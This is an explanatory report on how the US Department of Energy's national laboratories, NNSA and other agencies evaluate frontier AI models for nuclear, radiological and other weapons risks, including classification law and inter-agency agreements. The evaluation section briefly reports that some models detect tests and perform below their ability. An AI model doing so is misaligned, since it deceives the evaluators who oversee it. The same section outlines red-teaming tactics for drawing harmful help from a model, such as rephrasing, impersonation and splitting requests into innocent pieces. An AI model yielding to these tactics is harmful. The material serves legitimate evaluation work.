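# The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories as Government Testers of AI Models

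## What are the national laboratories, and what is an AI model evaluation?

The national laboratories are seventeen research institutions that belong to the US Department of Energy (DOE). Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began during the Second World War as parts of the atomic bomb project. The laboratories' work now ranges from nuclear warheads to particle physics, batteries and biology. Since 2024 the government has also used some of them to test whether advanced AI models could help someone build a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. These are frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general ability at their time. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called AI developers. DOE's page *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* describes the department as the government's lead for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological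 risk. DOE does this testing through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its semi-autonomous agency that runs the nuclear weapons program.

### The seventeen laboratories

Three of the laboratories report to NNSA and design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive itself. Los Alamos also makes plutonium parts for warheads, and Lawrence Livermore has a facility for research on dangerous pathogens. Sandia, with its main sites in the same two states, engineers the non-nuclear components and makes sure that the whole weapon works with the missile or aircraft that carries it.

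Ten more come under DOE's Office of Science. Some, such as Argonne, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest, are large and work across many fields, while others, such as Fermilab and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, focus on one. Office of Science laboratories can also do security work. Pacific Northwest, for example, lists nonproliferation and cybersecurity among its main concerns. The remaining four laboratories are Idaho (nuclear reactors), Savannah River (nuclear materials and cleanup), the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which until recently was the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

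The size of the laboratories' workforce depends on who is counted. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that never became law, gave a figure of over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. DOE's announcement of its Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program, which Brookhaven National Laboratory posted in November 2025, gave a figure of roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. The total is much higher when it includes administrators, technicians, guards and all other staff. The staff figures in the national laboratories' joint *At a Glance* profiles (2025) add up to about 75,000 for fiscal 2023, including about 35,000 at the three weapons laboratories.

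The weapons laboratories also account for a large share of research spending. In fiscal 2025 Sandia spent $4.7 billion on research and development, Los Alamos $4.1 billion and Livermore $2.2 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). Together they spent about a third of the total for all 41 research centers of this legal type, which include those of NASA and the Defense Department. The number of research personnel across the 41 centers fell from 102,712 in fiscal 2024 to 96,266 in fiscal 2025, according to the same office, though its count does not separate DOE's laboratories from the rest.

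### Weapons work without nuclear tests

The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992. Its warheads are aging, and the laboratories still have to judge whether each type would work and whether it is safe to store and handle. They do this through a program called stockpile stewardship, which made the weapons laboratories specialists in computer simulation.

Physicists write computer codes that simulate what happens inside a warhead as it detonates. They check the codes against records of the underground tests from before 1992 and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. When the codes and measurements disagree, the physicists have to find out why. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes several kinds of these experiments. In a hydrodynamic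 experiment, scientists subject a stand-in for plutonium to such pressure and shock that it begins to flow like a liquid. In a subcritical experiment, they compress real plutonium with high explosives, but not far enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Large lasers and pulsed-power machines reproduce, on a small scale, the temperatures and pressures of a detonation.

This work needed some of the fastest computers in the world and rules for deciding how far to trust their results. Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, name three practices: verification (does the code solve its equations correctly?), validation (do the equations match reality?) and uncertainty quantification (how wrong could the answer be?). They add that much of industry does not apply the same rigor. They work for the weapons laboratories and NNSA,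 so this is a self-assessment, but the underlying habit is real and has some bearing on AI. Stockpile scientists spend their careers using partial tests to judge how a warhead would perform in a detonation they are not allowed to carry out. An evaluator who asks whether a model could help build a weapon is in a similar position, because no one will allow a volunteer to finish the weapon as a test. The analogy is limited because a warhead obeys known physics, while no comparable theory predicts what a person and a language model can do together.

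### Who employs the staff

At most national laboratories, DOE owns the site and pays for the work, while a contractor runs the laboratory and hires the staff, so most people who work there are not civil servants. Stanford University operates SLAC, the accelerator laboratory beside its campus, and a partnership of Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California operates Los Alamos. The government directly operates only the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The other sixteen are "federally funded research and development centers", a category that Gallo (2026) describes in a Congressional Research Service report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

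The government uses contractors to run the laboratories mainly because it wants to recruit and keep scientists. Policymakers in the 1940s thought the civil service too rigid for this, and many of the federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. Contracts run for up to five years at a time, but the government can renew them repeatedly, and Pacific Northwest has operated under the same one since 1964. DOE can also replace a contractor without dismantling the laboratory, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety failures. DOE claims on the page of its *Office of Laboratory Policy* that contractors attract leading scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory. Even without civil service pay scales, however, the laboratories have difficulty recruiting and retaining the people they need, according to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists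 that drew on interviews with current and former staff of seven of them.

The laboratories are "in-house" in the sense that the government owns, funds and directs them, although their staff are not federal employees. Until a few years ago, the main federal survey of research funding classed these centers as outside performers, alongside universities and companies. The survey now counts them as part of the government because federal agencies direct their work and federal money covered 98.3 percent of their research spending in fiscal 2021, as Pece (2024) explains in *Reclassification of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers as Federal Intramural Performers*.

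Two legal features matter for AI testing. First, as Gallo explains, the government may give such a center sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not see. Second, the center must in return act objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. An AI developer that hands over an unreleased model has an obvious interest in such rules.

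The second is that a laboratory may work for agencies other than DOE when the private sector cannot supply what they need. Such work is routine, and accounted for more than a quarter of Sandia's operating costs in fiscal 2023. An agency with few weapons specialists, such as the Commerce Department's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can therefore turn to a laboratory instead of building its own. These arrangements do not guarantee good management. GAO has listed DOE's contract management as at high risk of waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, and NNSA's major contracts and projects are still on the list.

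### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can or will do. A frontier model's abilities come from training on enormous amounts of data. Developers don't program them in one by one, so they have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

A harmless example shows the steps. Suppose the worry were that a model could enable a complete beginner to tune a piano.

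Evaluators first choose the threat by specifying who is trying to do what, and with which resources. Here, a person has no training, a cheap tuning lever and a free weekend, and the result must satisfy a professional. Evaluators then break the job into stages and look for the ones that stop most people, because a model that helps only with the easy stages makes little difference. This process is called threat modeling. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends it along with capability evaluations.

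**Writing the tasks.** Some tasks have one right answer, such as how fast the interval between the F below middle C and the A above that F should pulsate in standard tuning (about seven times a second). Others involve diagnosing a practical problem, such as what a beginner did wrong when a string sounds right but has gone flat an hour later. These are harder to write because the writer has to know what goes wrong in practice as well as what the manuals contain.

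**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and it can change the result a great deal. Evaluators try different instructions, give the model tools such as web search or sound-analysis software, let it work for longer, or train it further on the subject. They also decide how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The 89 percent figure is the right one if the user could recognize the good answer among the bad ones, and the 20 percent figure is right otherwise. For example, a beginner tuning an instrument could recognize the good answer with an electronic tuner, but probably not by ear.

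Models are also harder to test on dangerous subjects because developers train them to refuse. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do without it. To measure ability, evaluators need a version with the safeguards off, which they usually have to request from the developer if the model's inner workings are private. Some models can now also tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behavior accordingly, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for Bengio's review, published by AAP. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that evaluators failed to elicit it, or that the model performed below its ability during the test.

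**Grading the answers.** A computer can mark the answer about the interval, but a piano tuner has to mark the advice about the drifting string, preferably against a written scale and with a second expert independently marking a sample. Evaluators often use another AI model for most of the marking, which is reasonable if they have checked its marks against the experts'.

Evaluators judge a model's uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means. A model might answer nine in ten questions correctly but provide almost no uplift, because every answer is in a library book. Evaluators should compare the model with what the person in the threat model would otherwise use, which today includes search engines and older AI models.

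A useful evaluation report gives the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the tools and number of attempts allowed, what the results were compared with, and what the evaluators did not test. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a task or the evaluators just did not get it to. When an evaluation concerns weapons, some of the detail has to stay secret, and for nuclear weapons the law also restricts who may write the questions.

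### Question sets, red teaming and uplift trials

Evaluators have three main ways of carrying out these steps, and headlines about a model "passing" or "failing" often blur them.

A question set is a fixed list of tasks with a marking scheme. It is easy to rerun, so it suits comparing one model with the next. But it only measures knowledge and reasoning in written answers, and strong models eventually get nearly everything right. Questions that leak onto the internet can also end up in a later model's training data.

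In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get the model to provide harmful help. They follow up, rephrase, pretend to be someone else, and split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. They find failures that a fixed list of test questions would miss. The results depend heavily on who does the testing and for how long, so failures may remain even if a team finds none in a week.

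An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Evaluators randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare their results. Of the three methods, this comes closest to answering the question officials care about, but it is slow and expensive, and small trials give imprecise results. Suppose sixty beginners try to tune a piano, thirty with the model and thirty with only the internet, and twelve of the first group succeed and six of the second. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to +43, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a very large one. In weapons trials, volunteers also cannot do the real task. They write plans or carry out safe laboratory exercises instead, and specialists have to judge what success at these implies about the real task.

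### The staffing problem

These steps require two kinds of expertise that one person rarely has. Choosing the threat, writing realistic tasks and grading the answers require someone who knows how weapons programs succeed and fail. Elicitation requires someone who knows how models behave. Much of that skill comes from long practice with frontier models, including unreleased ones, and most opportunities for such practice have been at the AI developers.

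A government that wants capable testers quickly therefore has good reason to hire people who learned the work at the companies it is testing. But these testers may be judging a product made by former colleagues, may still own shares in the company, or may hope to return to it. There appears to be no public count of how many government evaluators have this background, so the size of the problem is hard to estimate.

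The national laboratories are one possible alternative source. They already employ weapons designers and biodefense scientists, many with security clearances, and they have large computers and long experience with secret work. It is much less clear whether they have enough people who understand frontier models. The same Senate bill that cited over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers would also have required DOE to hire and train at least 500 new ones to meet the demand for AI talent, which suggests that its drafters did not think the existing staff would be enough. It is also unclear whether laboratory scientists can learn to do what developer-trained evaluators do, and whether their tests would be any more independent of the companies.

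## Why does testing nuclear knowledge need classified access?

An AI developer can hire virologists or chemists to write hard questions about their fields and mark a model's answers. Much of that work is sensitive, but most of it can legally be done in an ordinary office. Congress, however, has made much of the information about nuclear weapons secret by law. A company could hire a retired warhead designer, but the designer could not legally use classified information in the questions or tell the company which of the model's answers matched it.

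### Restricted Data

Officials classify most American government secrets under rules that the president issues, but nuclear weapons information has its own law. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress kept the wartime bomb project's strict controls and named the protected information Restricted Data, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

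The current definition of Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's page *Restricted Data* lists its three parts: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Read literally, this would cover much of the physics of nuclear power stations, but the government has released most of that, along with the basic principles of nuclear weapons. The Act, published on the government site govinfo, requires officials to keep reviewing what they can declassify "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and anything they have not released stays secret.

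Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, even a student working alone from library books. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, which Zhang and Henderson apply to AI in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Ordinary information, by contrast, stays public until an official classifies it. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

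To see Restricted Data lawfully, a person normally needs a security clearance. DOE's Q clearance can give access at every level up to Top Secret, while its L clearance covers only the lowest level, Confidential. The person must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information, so a cleared reactor engineer cannot look through warhead drawings out of curiosity. The government must also approve the building and the computers. A test that uses Restricted Data therefore needs testers who meet these requirements, and its questions and the model's answers must stay on approved computers in approved buildings.

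### The missing answer key

A grader without a clearance can check a model's detailed answer about a difficult stage of weapons development only against textbooks and published papers. Beyond what those sources cover, a correct answer and a made-up one can look equally convincing. Where the sources are wrong, the grader may mark a correct answer down. A test graded without classified access can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and the grader cannot tell which.

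A good physicist without a clearance could try to check a model's answer by calculation, since the laws of physics are not secret. But under the born-secret doctrine, a calculation that arrives at a classified result is itself Restricted Data, so the physicist would not be allowed to share it.

A cleared expert cannot mark the answers informally either, because DOE does not allow people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or deny to outsiders whether a public statement on a classified subject is accurate. Marking an answer correct would confirm it. If a company received a mark for each attempt at a multiple-choice question with four options, it would know the right answer after at most three tries. A laboratory can therefore return only broad findings to a developer without clearances, and the public can check even less.

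Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* that it works with NNSA, which has tested its Claude models for nuclear risk, because the information involved is sensitive. When the two built a classifier to flag worrying nuclear conversations, NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they generated hundreds of artificial test cases from example prompts that NNSA supplied, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. This approach suits a classifier, which has to recognize suspicious conversations, but it does not help an uncleared grader decide whether a model's technical answer is right, because the correct answer can be too sensitive to share even when the question is harmless.

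### When a model puts the pieces together

AI developers can keep classified documents and some public material out of their training data. A model might still produce Restricted Data, because public facts can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a cake order, a room booking and a friend's day off mean little separately, but someone who knows about all three may guess that there will be a surprise party.

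The government made this argument in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and DOE employees and written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. DOE conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Zhang and Henderson recount that the judge granted a preliminary injunction, though with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine's broad claim of government power is compatible with free speech.

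Another example is closer to what a language model does. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information, and the government classified the design. Nobody built the bomb, so the episode provides little evidence about whether it would have worked, but it shows that classification law can apply to a synthesis of public information by someone who never saw a secret.

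Current models are good at combining published work. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, experts who tested the model on biological weapons found it strong at synthesizing the published record, sometimes across several fields, but weaker at tasks that needed a new approach. These results concern biology and may not carry over to nuclear physics, but the same ability to synthesize made Morland's article a legal problem.

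What happens, then, if a model produces Restricted Data? No court has ruled on this. Zhang and Henderson think that the output could well count as an unlawful communication, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources, and that officials could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces. They also distinguish between two ways of releasing a model:

- If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers. Perhaps only a particular output would then be secret.
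- If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, anyone can run it without the filters. The weights themselves, or some of them, might then be born secret, and nobody could recall the copies.

The argument about weights is the more speculative of the two. It is hard to identify which of a model's billions of weights contain a given fact, and a rule that classified the whole model would be drastic.

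Zhang and Henderson suggest that, under the legal test, a company's public warnings about weapons risk could count as evidence that it had "reason to believe" its model might cause injury. The same logic could discourage careful testing. A company that works hard to draw nuclear secrets out of its model may end up with Restricted Data on an ordinary server and no cleared reviewer to identify it. It could avoid this problem by not testing, but the model would be just as capable. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use, since private conversations with officials may work only for a handful of large companies.

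### What the developers test themselves

Developers can still test a model with unclassified questions. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) gave an unusually clear account of how much such tests can show. OpenAI used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT.

One set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to nonproliferation, such as detection, reactor physics and enrichment technology. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or hands-on knowledge. Their topics included radiological devices, sabotage, illicit acquisition of radioactive material and improvised nuclear devices. Deep research, OpenAI's web-research system, scored highest on both, with 77 percent on the first set and 74 percent on the second. GPT-4.5 improved on the older GPT-4o by 9 percent on the second set, or about eight questions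 if that means percentage points.

These scores are difficult to interpret. If the 87 questions are treated as a random sample of everything an evaluator might ask, the 95 percent interval around the top score is roughly 65 to 83 percent. OpenAI compared several of its biology results with those of human experts, but in its discussion of the nuclear results it compares models only with each other. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, whereas a person trying to build something has no such list to choose from.

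The larger gap was that OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which it said limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". It still concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but repeated that this judgment was limited by what it could test. The conclusion was reasonable for a model that OpenAI did not consider to be at the frontier, but it rested partly on the physical difficulty of making a weapon, not only on the scores.

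Two months later, OpenAI changed how it handled nuclear risk. Its policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has "tracked" categories, which the company measures for each major release, and "research" categories, which it studies without routine measurement. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are tracked, while nuclear and radiological risk is a research category. OpenAI puts a subject in a research category either because the subject needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because the ability does no direct harm. The second reason hardly fits nuclear weapons, so the main reason is probably the difficulty of measurement.

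The 2026 system cards follow this division. OpenAI judges the models in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) against the same three tracked categories, none of which is nuclear. Anthropic also appears to have no nuclear threshold, at least in the Mythos Preview card, where the weapons thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has left much of the nuclear testing to NNSA, so a model may have been tested even if no score was published. Still, readers of these cards learn far less about nuclear risk than about biological risk.

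New laws have not closed this gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers, but its two higher risk tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and promises more research with national security officials.

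Google has kept nuclear and radiological testing in its published assessments. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what they could find on the internet. In the nuclear scenarios, the model's answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was on the web. Unnamed outside evaluators rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels, and thought its answers were too incomplete to provide significant uplift. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

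Evaluators don't need a clearance to use Google's method, which tests whether a model tells a beginner more than a web search would, because the comparison is with public information. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, likewise measure how much more a model helps a non-expert plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse than public tools alone. But when a model gives an answer on a classified subject that is not on the web, an uncleared evaluator may be unable to tell whether it is a valuable discovery or a mistake. These comparisons also do not settle whether an answer is legally Restricted Data, since a rearrangement of public facts can be Restricted Data without containing any new fact.

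### How much does knowledge matter?

There is a serious argument that the secrecy problem matters less than it seems, because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a chatbot cannot supply either. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that governments tightly control fissile material and the equipment for making it, and that the necessary facilities are expensive and hard to hide. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a WIRED article that Briefly excerpted, includes a similar argument that building a nuclear weapon is "a solved problem" because the original science is 80 years old, and that North Korea built one without a chatbot's help. Even Phillips thought that the paper design proved the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on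 stopping people at later steps.

This argument is convincing for a small group with no access to fissile material, because even perfect instructions would bring them little closer to a weapon.

The case for classified access is weaker for radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Most knowledge about them falls outside the definition of Restricted Data, so outside experts can test much of it, although some is sensitive or classified for other reasons. These devices would do much less damage than a nuclear bomb, but they can use radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, so controls on plutonium and enriched uranium do not prevent them.

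The argument is weakest for governments that want a bomb. A state may have money, engineers, a reactor and the patience to build secret facilities. For such a state, obtaining fissile material is partly a problem of knowledge, which is why Congress included its production in the definition of Restricted Data. A model that helped engineers get a plant working sooner would lower the physical barrier.

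North Korea's main plutonium-producing reactor began operating in 1986, and the country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Part of the delay came from a 1994 agreement with the United States that froze the reactor, and nobody knows how much of the rest could have been avoided with better technical advice. OpenAI's definition of the risk allows for the possibility that advice could speed up a weapons program, since it includes significantly accelerating a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected" as well as making one possible.

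Unclassified tests are also least informative about state programs. A competent weapons program already has the textbooks, so the most useful help would go beyond the public literature. Question-and-answer tests may not be enough to show whether a model can give that help. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government also test AI systems that can do research on their own, because such a system might use its tools to reconstruct a secret that isn't in its training data. Evaluators would need to know the secret already to judge whether the system had succeeded.

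## Which agency is responsible for testing what?

Which agency leads depends on the threat and on whether the test is classified. DOE, through NNSA, leads testing for nuclear and radiological weapons risks. The Commerce Department leads unclassified testing for most other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, has led classified testing of how well models can hack computers.

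This division comes from executive orders, presidential memoranda, and an agreement between DOE and the Department of Commerce, not from a statute. A later president can revoke the orders and memoranda without Congress. President Trump has revoked two of the three documents that gave DOE its part. The third, the agreement with Commerce, appears to be still in force, but it binds neither department.

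### The 2023 executive order

In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Biden told DOE to develop tools for evaluating AI models, along with testbeds, which are computing environments for running models under controlled conditions. The tools had to cover at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats, nuclear proliferation, and dangers to critical infrastructure and energy security.

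Biden also gave a role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement and writes technical guidelines for industry. NIST had to work with DOE to make testbeds available. Commerce founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models directly. DOE had weapons scientists and supercomputers, while Commerce had the new institute and long experience working with companies on standards. The two departments still had to decide which of them would test what.

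### The agreement between DOE and Commerce

They did so in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, a written statement of how the two intend to work together. DOE's under secretary for science signed it on July 22, 2024, and NIST's director signed a month later, on August 22. The administrator of NNSA signed as well. The main clauses divide the work as follows:

- DOE leads both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats.
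- Commerce leads unclassified evaluations for chemical, biological and cyber threats. It also leads on autonomy (how far a model can act without human help) and loss of control (whether people could still stop or correct it).
- DOE "performs" classified and unclassified evaluations for chemical and biological threats.
- Commerce leads negotiations with AI developers for access to their models, both for its own tests and for DOE's.

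DOE may run chemical and biological tests, but the memorandum puts no agency in charge of classified chemical, biological, or cyber testing.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. Commerce arranges access, and its evaluators test the model for the threats on their list. NNSA puts a copy on a classified system and asks it questions that draw on Restricted Data. If the answers are worrying, NNSA can give the classified findings only to Commerce staff who have the right clearance and a need to know, so the officials who negotiate with the developer might never see them.

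Commerce has no direct authority over the laboratories under this arrangement. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of DOE or NNSA, within the terms of each laboratory's operating contract. DOE also agreed to tell Commerce which testbeds are available, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems. It agreed to make its "best effort within existing processes" to meet requests for time on them, but did not commit to reserving any.

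The memorandum's general provisions are even weaker. They create no legally binding obligations and transfer no money, so each department pays its own costs. The memorandum expires after five years, in August 2029, and either department can withdraw earlier with thirty days' notice. If NNSA needed its staff and computers for other work, Commerce could object but could not hold NNSA to the agreement.

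The agreement's loose terms have some advantages. The departments could sign without waiting for Congress to provide funds, and they can add new subjects by written consent. Both can still work with others, so NNSA can deal directly with a developer, as it has with Anthropic.

### Deadlines for NNSA

Two months later the president turned parts of this agreement into instructions. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), often called NSM-25, confirmed that Commerce would lead voluntary unclassified testing before models were released, except for nuclear risk, which DOE would lead. It also set three deadlines for DOE, which was to act mainly through NNSA:

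- By February 21, 2025 (120 days), DOE had to "seek to develop" the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk. It would need computers for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations that staff kept up to date, an interface for human red teaming, and technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into a secure facility.
- By April 22, 2025 (180 days), DOE had to use this capability to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA's receiving it. Testers had to try the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after extra training or other modifications that might improve its performance.
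- By July 21, 2025 (270 days), and at least once a year after that, DOE had to send the president an assessment. It had to summarize each evaluation, recommend whether anyone needed to correct a problem, and judge whether the testing methods were good enough.

The instruction to test modified models made elicitation part of NNSA's job. A laboratory that only questioned the public version of a chatbot would not have followed the instruction.

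The 30-day limit was less demanding than it sounds because it began only when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", and by then the model could have been on sale for months. Testing was also voluntary for developers, so the limit never applied if a company did not hand over its model. Biden's wording was softer for DOE than for the NSA. DOE's instruction included the word "seek", while the NSA was simply told to develop a capability for classified cyber tests within the same 120 days.

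Biden also began to fill the gap in classified chemical and biological testing. DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had until May 22, 2025, to draw up a roadmap for such tests. Part of the task was to make sure that nobody could mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons, which is difficult when government scientists ask an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. By July 21, DOE had to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run classified tests.

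Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. Because the institute was part of the Department of Commerce, Commerce would usually be the one to tell a developer about a nuclear danger that NNSA had found.

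All of these deadlines fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months, so NNSA still had orders to test. But DOE sent its yearly assessments to the president and did not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadlines.

### Ten laboratories join a taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair, to coordinate the agencies (Department of Energy, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, 2024).

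DOE joined along with ten of its laboratories: the three weapons laboratories plus Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The other founding members were the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

Members were to work together to develop new evaluation methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. The group covered cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as weapons of mass destruction. Through TRAINS, the laboratories could take part in evaluations that Commerce leads. A microbiologist at Livermore, for example, could help design a biological test that the institute would run.

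The announcement did not include staffing or funding figures. A laboratory could belong by sending one person to meetings, so membership alone is poor evidence that it does much testing.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Executive Order 14110 instructed DOE in 2023 to build evaluation tools and testbeds. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but DOE did not need the instruction to continue this work.

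The AI Safety Institute also continued after the change of president. In 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept Commerce in the central role by having CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that had the relevant expertise.

The access clause of the 2024 agreement also seems to have survived in practice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI and the companies renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.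 Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.

Several terms of the May agreements matter to the laboratories:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public can use them, and continue after release.
- Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, which was still meeting.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments, which NNSA needs for any test that uses Restricted Data.

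Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none, which solves part of the refusal problem.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. It did not say how many concerned weapons or how many involved a laboratory. The total shows that Commerce had become an active tester, but not how much of the work the laboratories did.

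### Cyber testing goes to the NSA

A month after these agreements, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to create a separate, classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. Defense acts through the NSA, whose director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce, through NIST, is only consulted. The order does not mention DOE, though the lead departments may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

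Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

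The definition of a covered model may matter more for the laboratories than their absence from the list of agencies. A model qualifies only by its cyber abilities, so one that hacked poorly but gave excellent advice on enriching uranium would fall outside this process, and NNSA would have to obtain it another way. A general-purpose model that is very good at giving nuclear advice is likely to be strong at hacking too, so most frontier models may qualify anyway, but a specialized science model might not.

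The administration finished designing the tests by early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Trump provided no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

### Trump replaces the 2024 memorandum

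On June 5, three days after the cyber order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mainly covers how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but one sentence rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended the instruction to build a nuclear testing capability, the 30-day limit on evaluations, the yearly assessment for the president and the duty to share results with CAISI.

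The new memorandum gives DOE several other jobs:

- help to plan secure computing facilities, including a "test range" for national security uses of AI;
- help to protect American AI developers from theft, which may include joint red-teaming exercises;
- apply AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission;
- help to set up exchanges of data and models among security agencies.

None of these is a public instruction to test commercial models for nuclear risk. In context, the purpose of the red teaming is to secure the companies' technology against attackers. Trump also asked the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security, but gave DOE no part in that task.

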